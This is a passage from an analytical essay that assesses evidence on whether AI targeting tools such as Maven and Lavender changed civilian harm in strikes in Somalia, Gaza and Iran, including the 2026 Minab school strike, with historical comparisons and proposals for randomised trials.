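President Trump lifted the near-certainty rule on 30 March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, by declaring southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". In such areas the military needs only "reasonable certainty" that a strike will hurt no civilians, according to Good Morning America. The change also moved strike approval from the White House to lower commands, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the military also came to use private contractors more extensively.

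The monthly rate of strikes shows when the campaign grew. The 2016 figure comes from Airwars, the next two from Amnesty International (2019) and the last from The Intercept (2020). These figures are lower than Shabibi's because they leave out many alleged strikes.

| Period | Strikes | Strikes per month | Rules | Maven in Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | 1.2 | Strict | No |
| April to December 2017 | 34 | 3.8 | Looser | Only from December |
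| 2018 | 47 | 3.9 | Looser | Yes |
| 2019 | 63 | 5.3 | Looser | Yes |

The strike rate tripled when the rules changed, then barely changed in Maven's first full year. It rose again in 2019, but the increase came in the first two months, when Amnesty International counted 24 strikes. The other ten months averaged 3.9 strikes a month, the same as in 2018. Maven may have contributed to the early 2019 increase, but a tool that steadily made targets easier to find would more likely have caused a lasting one.

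The change in rules seriously weakens Shabibi's comparison. The "before" period includes about sixteen months under the strict rules and eight under the looser ones, while the looser rules applied throughout the "after" period. A fairer test would compare April to December 2017 with 2018, when the rules were the same and only Maven was new. That leaves 34 strikes in the first period and 47 in the second, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

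The looser rules could also explain the greater harm per strike, since they allowed crews to fire with less confidence that no civilians were there. A drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 told The Intercept that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He had worked with special forces in Afghanistan and found them much more careful. In Manson's book, Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, similarly called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

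So Maven could have helped even though harm rose. Suppose the new rules and weak vetting alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.60. Since the actual figure was 0.52, Maven would have prevented about 13 deaths over the 153 strikes. If they would have raised it only to 0.45, Maven would have caused about 10. The totals can't be used to tell which assumption is more likely. Shabibi's article is right that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Its headline is also accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that Maven caused the deaths, and the evidence for that is equally weak.

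### Changes in who was counting

Some of the rise may come from better reporting. Airwars took over the monitoring of Somalia from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019 and spent nine months reviewing the old cases. Airwars (2020) reports that this added hundreds of local sources, including videos and social media posts, and raised the estimate of civilians killed since 2007 from 10–58 to 71–139. The review covered the earlier years as well, so it didn't inflate only the later ones. But researchers looking back at 2016 can find only material that is still online, whereas they could follow events in late 2019 as they happened.

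Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars's main estimate, which leaves out claims from a single source, has a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007. The figures in the Maven analysis probably include weaker claims, unless Airwars has revised its records since. Including them would bias the comparison if weak claims became more common.

AFRICOM told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2019 that the insurgent group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced some civilians into making false claims. If so, false reports might well have multiplied along with the strikes. But AFRICOM's records contained more allegations than it made public. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept. That August, New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism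 Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) counted 50 strikes since January and no reported civilian casualties.

A similar analysis of today's much improved Maven would be harder. The United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but AFRICOM stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

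### The opposite result in Iraq and Syria

Maven was introduced in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia, according to Shabibi. Airwars' *Annual report 2020* (2021) gives the minimum number of civilians reportedly killed there by the American-led coalition as 4,677 in 2017, 846 in 2018 and 467 in 2019. The method used for Somalia would show that deaths fell by 90% within two years of Maven's introduction.

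The fall shouldn't be credited to Maven, because coalition forces and their allies had taken Mosul and Raqqa by October 2017, after months of bombing crowded streets, and the later fighting was mostly in smaller places. The same objection applies to Somalia, where the rules changed, so the rise there shouldn't be counted against Maven without a reason for treating the two cases differently.

### The claims about Lavender

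Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They gave the figure of 37,000 marked men. They also said that early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% had a connection to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and got permission to use the lists widely. The 20-second approval time mentioned earlier comes from one officer's account of his own work, and he said he used the time mainly to check that the target was a man.

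The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently to see whether it met the legal conditions.

The two accounts partly overlap. The officers also said that a human approved each name, and both descriptions could fit a database that combines signs of membership into a ranking. The accounts differ on whether the human review was meaningful. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that the target is male would catch almost none of the errors that matter, because a misidentified civilian man would pass. Records of which files analysts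 opened, and for how long, could show who is right, but the Israeli military hasn't published any.

### What a 10% error rate means

If the sample was random and contained, say, 400 names, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%, which would mean that about 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 people named were wrongly marked. This inference is reasonable and alarming, but it depends on several conditions.

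The error rate applies only to the cut-off in use when staff took the sample. Abraham's sources said the number of names kept changing as commanders raised or lowered the cut-off for counting someone as a militant. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 highest-ranked names were wrong, and 16% of the next 17,000. The whole list would have an error rate of 10%, but officers who moved from the first group to the second would be wrong about three times as often.

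The accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly looked for a connection to an armed group, and Abraham reports that Lavender's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run interior security ministry. A clerk at the ministry could therefore count as a correct identification without being a lawful target. The checkers presumably also used the same intelligence files as the software, so they could have confirmed its mistakes.

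The figure also doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed, or how often it correctly left civilians unmarked. If it wrongly marked about 3,700 people in a population of over two million, it would have left more than 99% of civilians unmarked, so someone could use the same results to advertise it as more than 99% accurate on civilians.

A target list's 10% error rate is the share of listed people who are not militants, and the share of civilians among the dead can be much higher. If officers use such a list to bomb 100 men at home, and each bomb kills the man and five civilians, the strikes kill 90 militants and 510 civilians. A perfect list would reduce the civilian deaths to 500. Choosing times or weapons that kill half as many bystanders would reduce them to 260, even with the same flawed list.

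### The number of civilians commanders would accept

Abraham's article reported that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 when targeting a senior one. The New York Times provided much stronger evidence of this in December 2024 with *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, for which its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets. In earlier wars, officers could sometimes risk five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had consistently followed the law.

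Totals from earlier wars are consistent with these limits having mattered greatly. According to The Guardian's account of Israeli figures, the military struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in the 2014 war, and a UN inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths, or about 0.4 per target. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the military struck 15,000 targets, and Gaza's health ministry reported about 11,000 deaths, or 0.7 per target. This increase is weak evidence against the AI tools, because Israel reportedly already had Gospel in the short war of May 2021. It made about 1,500 strikes in that war and about 260 Palestinians died, or roughly 0.2 per strike.

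These ratios are crude. They count fighters as well as civilians and include people who died in other ways, and a target isn't the same as a strike. But both the lowest and the highest of the three come from wars fought with Gospel, so the presence of the tool can't explain the difference by itself. The limits on civilian deaths are a more plausible explanation, along with the weapons used, the ground invasion and the intensity of the war.

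Looser limits on civilian harm don't rule out the possibility that the tools also contributed to the deaths. A high limit per strike leads to many deaths only if officers have many targets to apply it to, and the New York Times also reported that Israel turned to AI to find new targets after it had quickly used up its prewar list. If a tool triples the number of strikes and looser limits triple the deaths in each, nine times as many people die. Because the two effects multiply, it makes little sense to assign each a share of the deaths.

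### Iran and the speed of the 2026 campaign

American officials reported more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and about 11,000 in the first month. Terrill reported 2,000 in the first four days. By these figures, the pace dropped after the first day to roughly 330 targets a day over the next three days, and the average for the month was about 370 a day.

The most famous number from the war comes from its first day, which was also its least typical. Planners had probably prepared those targets over weeks or months, as they do for any opening attack. Software may have saved them a lot of work, but the first-day number is weak evidence of how fast staff could find and check new targets during the fighting. A high pace also doesn't require AI. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American study of the 1991 war, counted roughly 40,000 strikes in 43 days.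 A strike by its definition is not the same as a target, and the coalition used far more aircraft and staff, but it evidently managed an enormous air campaign with printed maps and telephones.

The claims that AI tools save time and protect civilians come from people with an interest in defending the tools. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the war, said that AI tools reduced work that took hours or days to seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir, which sells Maven, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. The deputy defence secretary had written earlier that year that Maven would become a permanent Pentagon programme, so both the military and the company had that decision to defend.

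Cooper's claim about speed is believable for tasks such as searching databases, and it fits what soldiers reported from exercises. But nothing published about the war supports Palantir's claim about civilians. Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day for the newest Maven suggests that it could process far more targets than there were strikes, even on the first day. Aircraft, bombs or human approval must therefore have limited the campaign. Staff might then have had time for more checks, or they might have been choosing from a list far too long for anyone to check. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared the latter, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

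Civilian harm per strike would be a useful measure, but the United States has published no official count from which to calculate it. Dividing an overall Iranian death toll by the number of American targets would be misleading, because Israel was bombing the country at the same time. The attack on the school in Minab would strongly affect any average. There is also no obvious earlier campaign to use as a baseline. The previous American attack on Iran, in June 2025, hit three nuclear sites in one night, which is too little to compare with a campaign against 13,000 targets.

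### What would isolate the tool

The most useful addition to a before-and-after comparison would be a similar unit that didn't have the tool. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the units without the tool from the change in the units with it. For example, two headquarters might each hit the wrong target in 10% of strikes before the rules loosen for both and one of them gets the tool. If that headquarters' wrong-target rate then rises to 13% while the other's rises to 16%, someone comparing only its own before and after rates would attribute a 3-point increase to the tool, when the tool probably prevented a further 3-point increase.

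This comparison works only if the two rates would have moved together without the tool. Researchers can check whether they moved together in the past, but a commander who asks for the tool because he expects heavy fighting would still spoil the comparison. Iraq and Syria can't serve as a comparison for Somalia, because Maven arrived there at the same time as in Somalia and the wars were so different. An army that introduced a tool in one headquarters at a time, in random order, would provide a much better comparison.

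Without a second unit for comparison, researchers have to rely more on timing. The rules, the weapons and the kind of fighting would all need to stay the same for long enough before and after the tool arrived, and researchers would need monthly figures to see whether anything shifted in the month it arrived. Israel's limits on civilian deaths offer a possible test of the reverse case, where the rules change and the tool stays. According to the New York Times, Israel halved the number of civilians it would risk for low-ranking militants in November 2023, while it presumably kept Lavender. A sharp fall in deaths per strike that month would suggest how much the limits mattered, though the ground invasion and the flight of people from northern Gaza were also changing the numbers.

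The method of counting also has to stay constant. One group should investigate both periods with the same kinds of sources and the same standard of proof, preferably without knowing which strikes involved the tool. It would also need the number of targets that staff considered and rejected, because a count of strikes alone can't show why strikes increased. Strikes would rise if nominations doubled and officers rejected the same share as before, because the tool had given them more targets. They would also rise if nominations stayed level and officers rejected fewer, which would mean their standards had slipped.

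## Investigations of single strikes that went wrong

Campaign totals can show whether harm rose or fell, but not why officers attacked a particular building. To learn that, investigators have to reconstruct what the staff knew, what the software displayed and who approved the attack. In the Iran war, reporters have looked most closely at the strike that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab on 28 February 2026.

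### The school and the strike

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to AP (2026), the building was the Guard's until it was fenced off and converted over a decade ago. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and that by 2016 there was a fence between them and a separate entrance. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

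Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds on the first morning of the war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Staff were already phoning parents to collect their children.

The missiles hit what planners had aimed at. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, carried by TribLive, found precise hits on at least six Guard buildings as well as the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called them all "picture perfect". The mistake was therefore in identifying the building, and a more accurate weapon would still have destroyed the school.

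There is no agreed death toll, partly because Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in June, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), but more than 150 in September. The highest count of children killed, 168, may be a count of everyone killed. SAN cites Iranian state media for the figure of 168 children, but AP and the introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), a report from an Iranian newspaper, give 168 as the total toll.

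| Source | Children killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the day, via AP | Not given | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| Amnesty International, via SAN | 120 | 156 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | About 120 | Nearly 200 |
| Introduction to Mohammadi | 110 pupils | 168 |
| Iranian state media, via SAN | 168 | 182 |

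Except in the last row, the counts of children range from 110 to 123, so the sources disagree mostly about the adults. In March, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* said that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the death toll. Since then, Amnesty International and a UN fact-finding mission have both put the total above 150. The American government has not published a figure.

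### How the building stayed on the target list

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the analyst's note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them corrected the official entry.

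That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

In late February, the White House demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. In earlier conflicts, they had spent hours preparing each list of proposed targets, which included judging how well the targets served the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification as a Guard facility and became a recommended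 target for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this.

The command's civilian harm team did not review the site either. Such reviews had become routine but were not required. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, but the officials also blamed a separate decision to leave it out of planning.

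CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes that relied on those records anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites mostly unverified.

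The Pentagon's own report might settle much of this. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted it in April. In September, officials called it nearly complete. In October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That clause may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

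### Four accounts of the cause

| Account | Main cause given | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | People who compiled the target list missed the changes | Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Los Angeles Times, June | The analyst's note sat in a tool that wasn't linked to the database | People familiar with the inquiry |
| CNN, July, via SAN | Commanders went ahead despite warnings | People familiar with the decisions |
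| Los Angeles Times, September | Stale data, haste, staff cuts and over-reliance on Maven together | Officials directly involved in the inquiry |

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. But much of his article describes what normally happens to a target chosen in advance. Reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would have sent any anomaly to computer vision software for a closer comparison of images. His sources didn't know whether anyone had requested that comparison.

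Both accounts in the Los Angeles Times are Bloomberg reports about the same inquiry, so they aren't independent. They are consistent, though. The June report covers how the error survived for years, and the September report adds why nobody caught it in the final days. CNN's sources separately described a tool that recorded the changes without passing them on, so the tool's failure is the best-supported part of the story.

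The claim about over-reliance on Maven is less well supported. It rests on unnamed officials, who have not publicly identified any check that someone skipped because they thought Maven had done it. Klare notes that in March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". The inquiry may have learned more by September, or the later claim may have come from different officials. Officers facing blame have a reason to fault the software, and its supporters have a reason to fault the officers.

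Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements could be true even if the officials are right, because the software may have worked as its makers intended while its users believed it was doing something else. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

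CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the September one. If the old records carried warnings, another system had already detected the stale data, and staff didn't need Maven to do it. Perhaps the warnings were in the database but did not appear on the Maven screen, and staff took their absence as a good sign. In that case, a change to the display might have saved the school. Or perhaps the warnings appeared and commanders dismissed them, in which case the people in charge knew of the risk and accepted it, and better software would not have helped much. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review, which fits the first possibility better. But CNN's sources said that some Iranian records carried warnings, and it is unclear whether this building's record was one of them.

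*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI didn't create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions at unprecedented speed, leaving fewer chances to verify it. The first claim is well supported. The second mixes the effect of AI with that of the short deadline, which the officials attributed to the White House's demand for a huge opening attack. Maven may have made it possible to meet that deadline, but the same order could also have rushed a staff working on paper.

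### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

To judge whether AI tools improve decisions, the most important comparison is with what the same staff would have done with the same database and order but without Maven. The building had been misclassified years before the campaign, and every reviewer would have started from that classification. If the staff had still struck 1,000 targets that day without Maven, the school would probably have been one of them, because the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list and the building looked like part of its base.

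Maven might have made the difference in two ways. Without it, staff might have prepared only a few hundred targets, or they might have checked more of the records themselves, knowing that no software was looking for stale data. No published evidence shows how many targets they could have prepared by hand, or whether they checked Maven's recommendations less thoroughly than other targets. The case therefore shows that the tool, as staff used it, failed to improve the decision even though the correct information was publicly available online, but it doesn't show that the tool made the decision worse.

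### Four changes that might have saved the school

The strongest evidence that more time with the same data would not have helped is that analysts had already reviewed the building several times in peacetime, with no attack a few days away, and left the database entry unchanged. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at something new. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. A newer image would have helped, although a football pitch isn't conclusive, since soldiers play football too. The painted walls also look much more telling to someone who already knows that the building was a school.

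Still, the systems did carry warnings about old records, and a staff with more time would have had less reason to pass over them. American doctrine also includes optional target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If vetting took two hours per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, which is a manageable workload. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

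A tool that checked each target against public sources would have had a better chance of catching the error, because in this case the public sources were right. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Minab school appeared in business listings and that commercially available satellite images showed the walls and entrances separating it from the base. Some targeting experts have proposed software that compares targets with services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a human. Palantir has since built a similar tool, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the tool had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many, or how many false alarms it had raised. Flagging the Minab school would be weak evidence that the tool works, because its designers knew about the school when they built it.

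False alarms would matter less here than for software that warns a drone crew seconds before firing. If 5 of 1,000 targets were really civilian sites, and the tool flagged 4 of those and 5% of the rest, analysts would have 54 flags to check instead of 1,000 files. At two hours per flag, that is about a week's work for three people. The flags would also be specific, and a warning that a building is listed as a girls' school is much harder to dismiss than a warning that its record is old. Much of the intelligence for the opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old, so a commander who heeded every warning about an old record would have had to postpone much of the attack.

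This remedy has limits that aren't apparent from the Minab case. Many places in Somalia or rural Syria have no business listing. An enemy who knows about the check could also list a barracks as a clinic, so a person would still have to decide what each flag means. And if the new feature works fairly well, staff who wrongly assumed that Maven checked for stale data will now be partly right, and may check even less themselves.

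A shorter target list could have saved the school, either by leaving it out or by giving analysts time to check it. If analysts could update 400 records before the deadline, a list of 1,000 targets would leave 600 unchecked, and fixed sites like this one would come last. They could check every target on a list of 400. The base itself would probably have stayed on a shorter list, given how much priority planners gave to the Guard's navy. But the school was one of at least seven buildings that the missiles hit there, and planners with fewer missiles might have left it out. The military drawback of a shorter list is that Iran would have kept some weapons for longer, when the planners' aim was to paralyse its forces before they could respond. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the last few hundred targets contributed to that aim.

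The last change is a full civilian harm team. Its job included mapping where civilians live and work around a target, close to what this case needed, and it would have looked at evidence other than the target database. Ten people working five eight-hour days would have had 24 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, compared with about two and a half minutes for one person. They could also have worked area by area, comparing a list of every school in Minab with the targets there. But restoring the staff would have achieved nothing if planners still left the team out. Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. The wrong entry also stayed on the target list during the years when the team was fully staffed, though nobody has said whether the team ever looked at that part of the list.

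Of the four changes, the check against public sources has the most direct evidence in its favour, followed by the civilian harm review, because both would have brought in information from outside the database. More time and fewer targets would have made such a check easier but would not have guaranteed that anyone did it. The changes also overlap. If any one of three missing checks would have caught the mistake, then carrying out any one of them would have saved the children.

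### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which combined radar and other data for the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and compared the crew's recollections with the system's data tapes.

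According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use. Crew members had reported that it was a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data had played a major role, after an early report of a fighter led the crew to expect one.

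Some later writers inaccurately describe this as overruling a machine that had identified the aircraft correctly. The system had the right altitude, but the large screens in front of the captain didn't display it, and someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat to his ship. That is some evidence that people could have decided correctly with the information available, although the Sides was not in a gun battle at the time.

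The inquiry could distinguish the machine's data from what the crew believed only because the tapes survived. An investigator of the Minab strike would need equivalent records from Maven, including any that show whether the screen displayed a warning about old data when the commander approved the target.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

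In the Tornado case, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. The British board of inquiry found the classification criteria too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have had. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The electronic identification that should have marked the Tornado as friendly did not work.

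Patriot could also run in an automatic mode, so it is not purely a decision-support system. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position to an officer approving a target nomination, with almost no time and no independent evidence. The crew was also likely to be wrong if it fired at anything that looked like an attack from an aircraft. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, while coalition pilots flew tens of thousands of sorties, so nearly every aircraft on a Patriot screen was friendly. When real enemies are that rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it was accurate on a test range.

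### The van near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in northern Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. During the raid, aircraft fired on a van, killing two men and maiming a third. Maven reportedly detected what human analysts had missed. The military decided that the van had shown hostile intent, but the survivor told NPR that he and the others were civilians.

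If the survivor is right, the software may have detected the van correctly and still contributed to a wrong strike. A detection shows that something is there, but not who it is or what they intend, and the troops had to judge both in the middle of a raid. Without Maven, they might never have noticed the van, and the men might have driven home. Or they might have noticed it later, when it was closer, and had even less time to find out who was inside. The reporting on Maven's role isn't enough to determine which would have happened. The case illustrates why correct detections should not count as good strike decisions until somebody has established what followed from them.

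### What cases can and can't reveal

Single cases are the best evidence of how mistakes get through. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, the Patriot crew believed a wrong classification, and at Minab the people and the software apparently relied on the same wrong entry. These failures need different remedies. A clearer display might have helped the Vincennes crew, but at Minab it would only have made the wrong classification easier to read. An experiment with aircraft silhouettes would be unlikely to reveal a note stuck in an unconnected database, because the researchers wouldn't have thought to include one.

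But cases can't show how common a mechanism is. The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry into Minab after more than a hundred children died and reporters around the world asked why. If another missile that morning hit a disused warehouse listed in the database as an arms depot, probably nobody has investigated it. If the school was the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the wrong-target rate was 0.1%, which would be remarkably low. If there were 50 others that nobody has investigated, it was about 5%. Even a complete account of the school strike wouldn't establish which rate is closer to the truth.

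The use of an AI tool in a strike that went wrong is also, by itself, only weak evidence that the tool contributed to the failure. If Maven supported 95% of the strikes in Iran and made no difference to any of them, about 95% of the failures would still involve Maven. Critics who list failures involving AI need to know how often it was used in strikes that went well. The same objection applies to defenders of the tools who list failures due to humans, since humans are involved in every strike.

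The 2003 Patriot incidents are unusual because an official review also examined the system's wider record. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that up to 60 Patriot units had operated alongside about 41,000 coalition sorties. That gave the batteries possibly millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone. The batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which the Board counted eight as confirmed kills and one as probable. A report on the Tornado shootdown alone would not include these figures. Even so, they don't show whether the automation was worth having, because crews working more slowly without it might have spared the aircraft but missed some of the missiles.

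Mistakes that a tool prevents are the hardest to find. If Maven had flagged the Minab school and an analyst had removed it from the target list, the children would have survived and no journalist would have heard about it. The anomalies that Palantir's new feature has reportedly caught may include cases like that, but they may also include lawful targets with an out-of-date photograph. So far, the only public evidence that the feature has caught any anomalies is a remark by one anonymous person.

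## How to test whether an AI tool improves strike decisions

A planned trial can show, at least on average, what staff would have decided without the tool, because its organisers choose beforehand who gets the advice and what to record. The closest precedent is the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, mentioned earlier, where officials also had to judge quickly, on incomplete information, how dangerous someone was.

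### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

After an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge, either releases the person without payment or demands cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The score uses the person's age, charge and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

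*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people rated 5 for new crime, judges released 45% without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. Showing judges the score did not significantly change the share of cases followed by a new crime (28% with the score and 27% without it), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

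Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses as explanations. The score may have been too weak, since people rated high-risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated low-risk. Bail decisions may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another, so even a perfect score could have prevented little misbehavior. A trial of an AI tool could find no effect for similar reasons. The tool might be poor at telling barracks from clinics, or it might help staff choose well among targets whose destruction hardly affects the war.

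Results from other courts are similar. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. He distinguishes a tool's accuracy, its accuracy compared with a judge's, and its effect on judges' decisions. The public accuracy figures for Maven cover only the first two.

### How the researchers handled the missing outcomes

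Court records don't show which demands for bail were unnecessary, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the judge's mistakes with and without the score. Because cases were assigned at random, two groups of equal size contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge releases 20 more of these people in one group, that group has about 20 fewer unnecessary demands for bail.

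The same reasoning gives a formula for a strike trial. Let *S* be right strikes per candidate target and *W* be wrong strikes per candidate, with 1 for candidates judged with the tool and 0 for those judged without it. The tool's effect on the expected loss defined earlier is then

R(1) − R(0) = *c* × (*W*₁ − *W*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

where *c* is again how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. Everything on the right except *c* comes from places that staff attacked. Suppose each group has 1,000 candidates, and staff make 340 right strikes and 25 wrong ones with the tool, compared with 300 and 20 without it. The tool then helped in the view of anyone who thinks a wrong strike is less than eight times as bad as a missed target.

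Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with those that would result from following the score alone, although the trial never tested this. In the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the score, the researchers could still calculate its recommendation. The judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended bail, and the records show how they behaved. Nobody knows how another 89 people would have behaved if released, because the judge demanded bail from them when the score recommended release. The researchers assumed the best and then the worst about such cases to calculate a range for the difference between the judge and the score.

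The method requires that the score affect people only through the judge's decision. The researchers also used only first arrests, so that one hearing was less likely to affect another. A strike staff could not separate its decisions so easily, because an officer who has learned from the tool that a certain roof usually covers a radar will still know this when the tool is off.

Their analysis, which they present as an illustration of the method, covers 1,891 hearings, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of hearings without the score and 26% with it, so the score apparently had more effect on which defendants faced cash bail than on how many did. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and so would following Llama 3, a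 large language model that the researchers gave the same facts.

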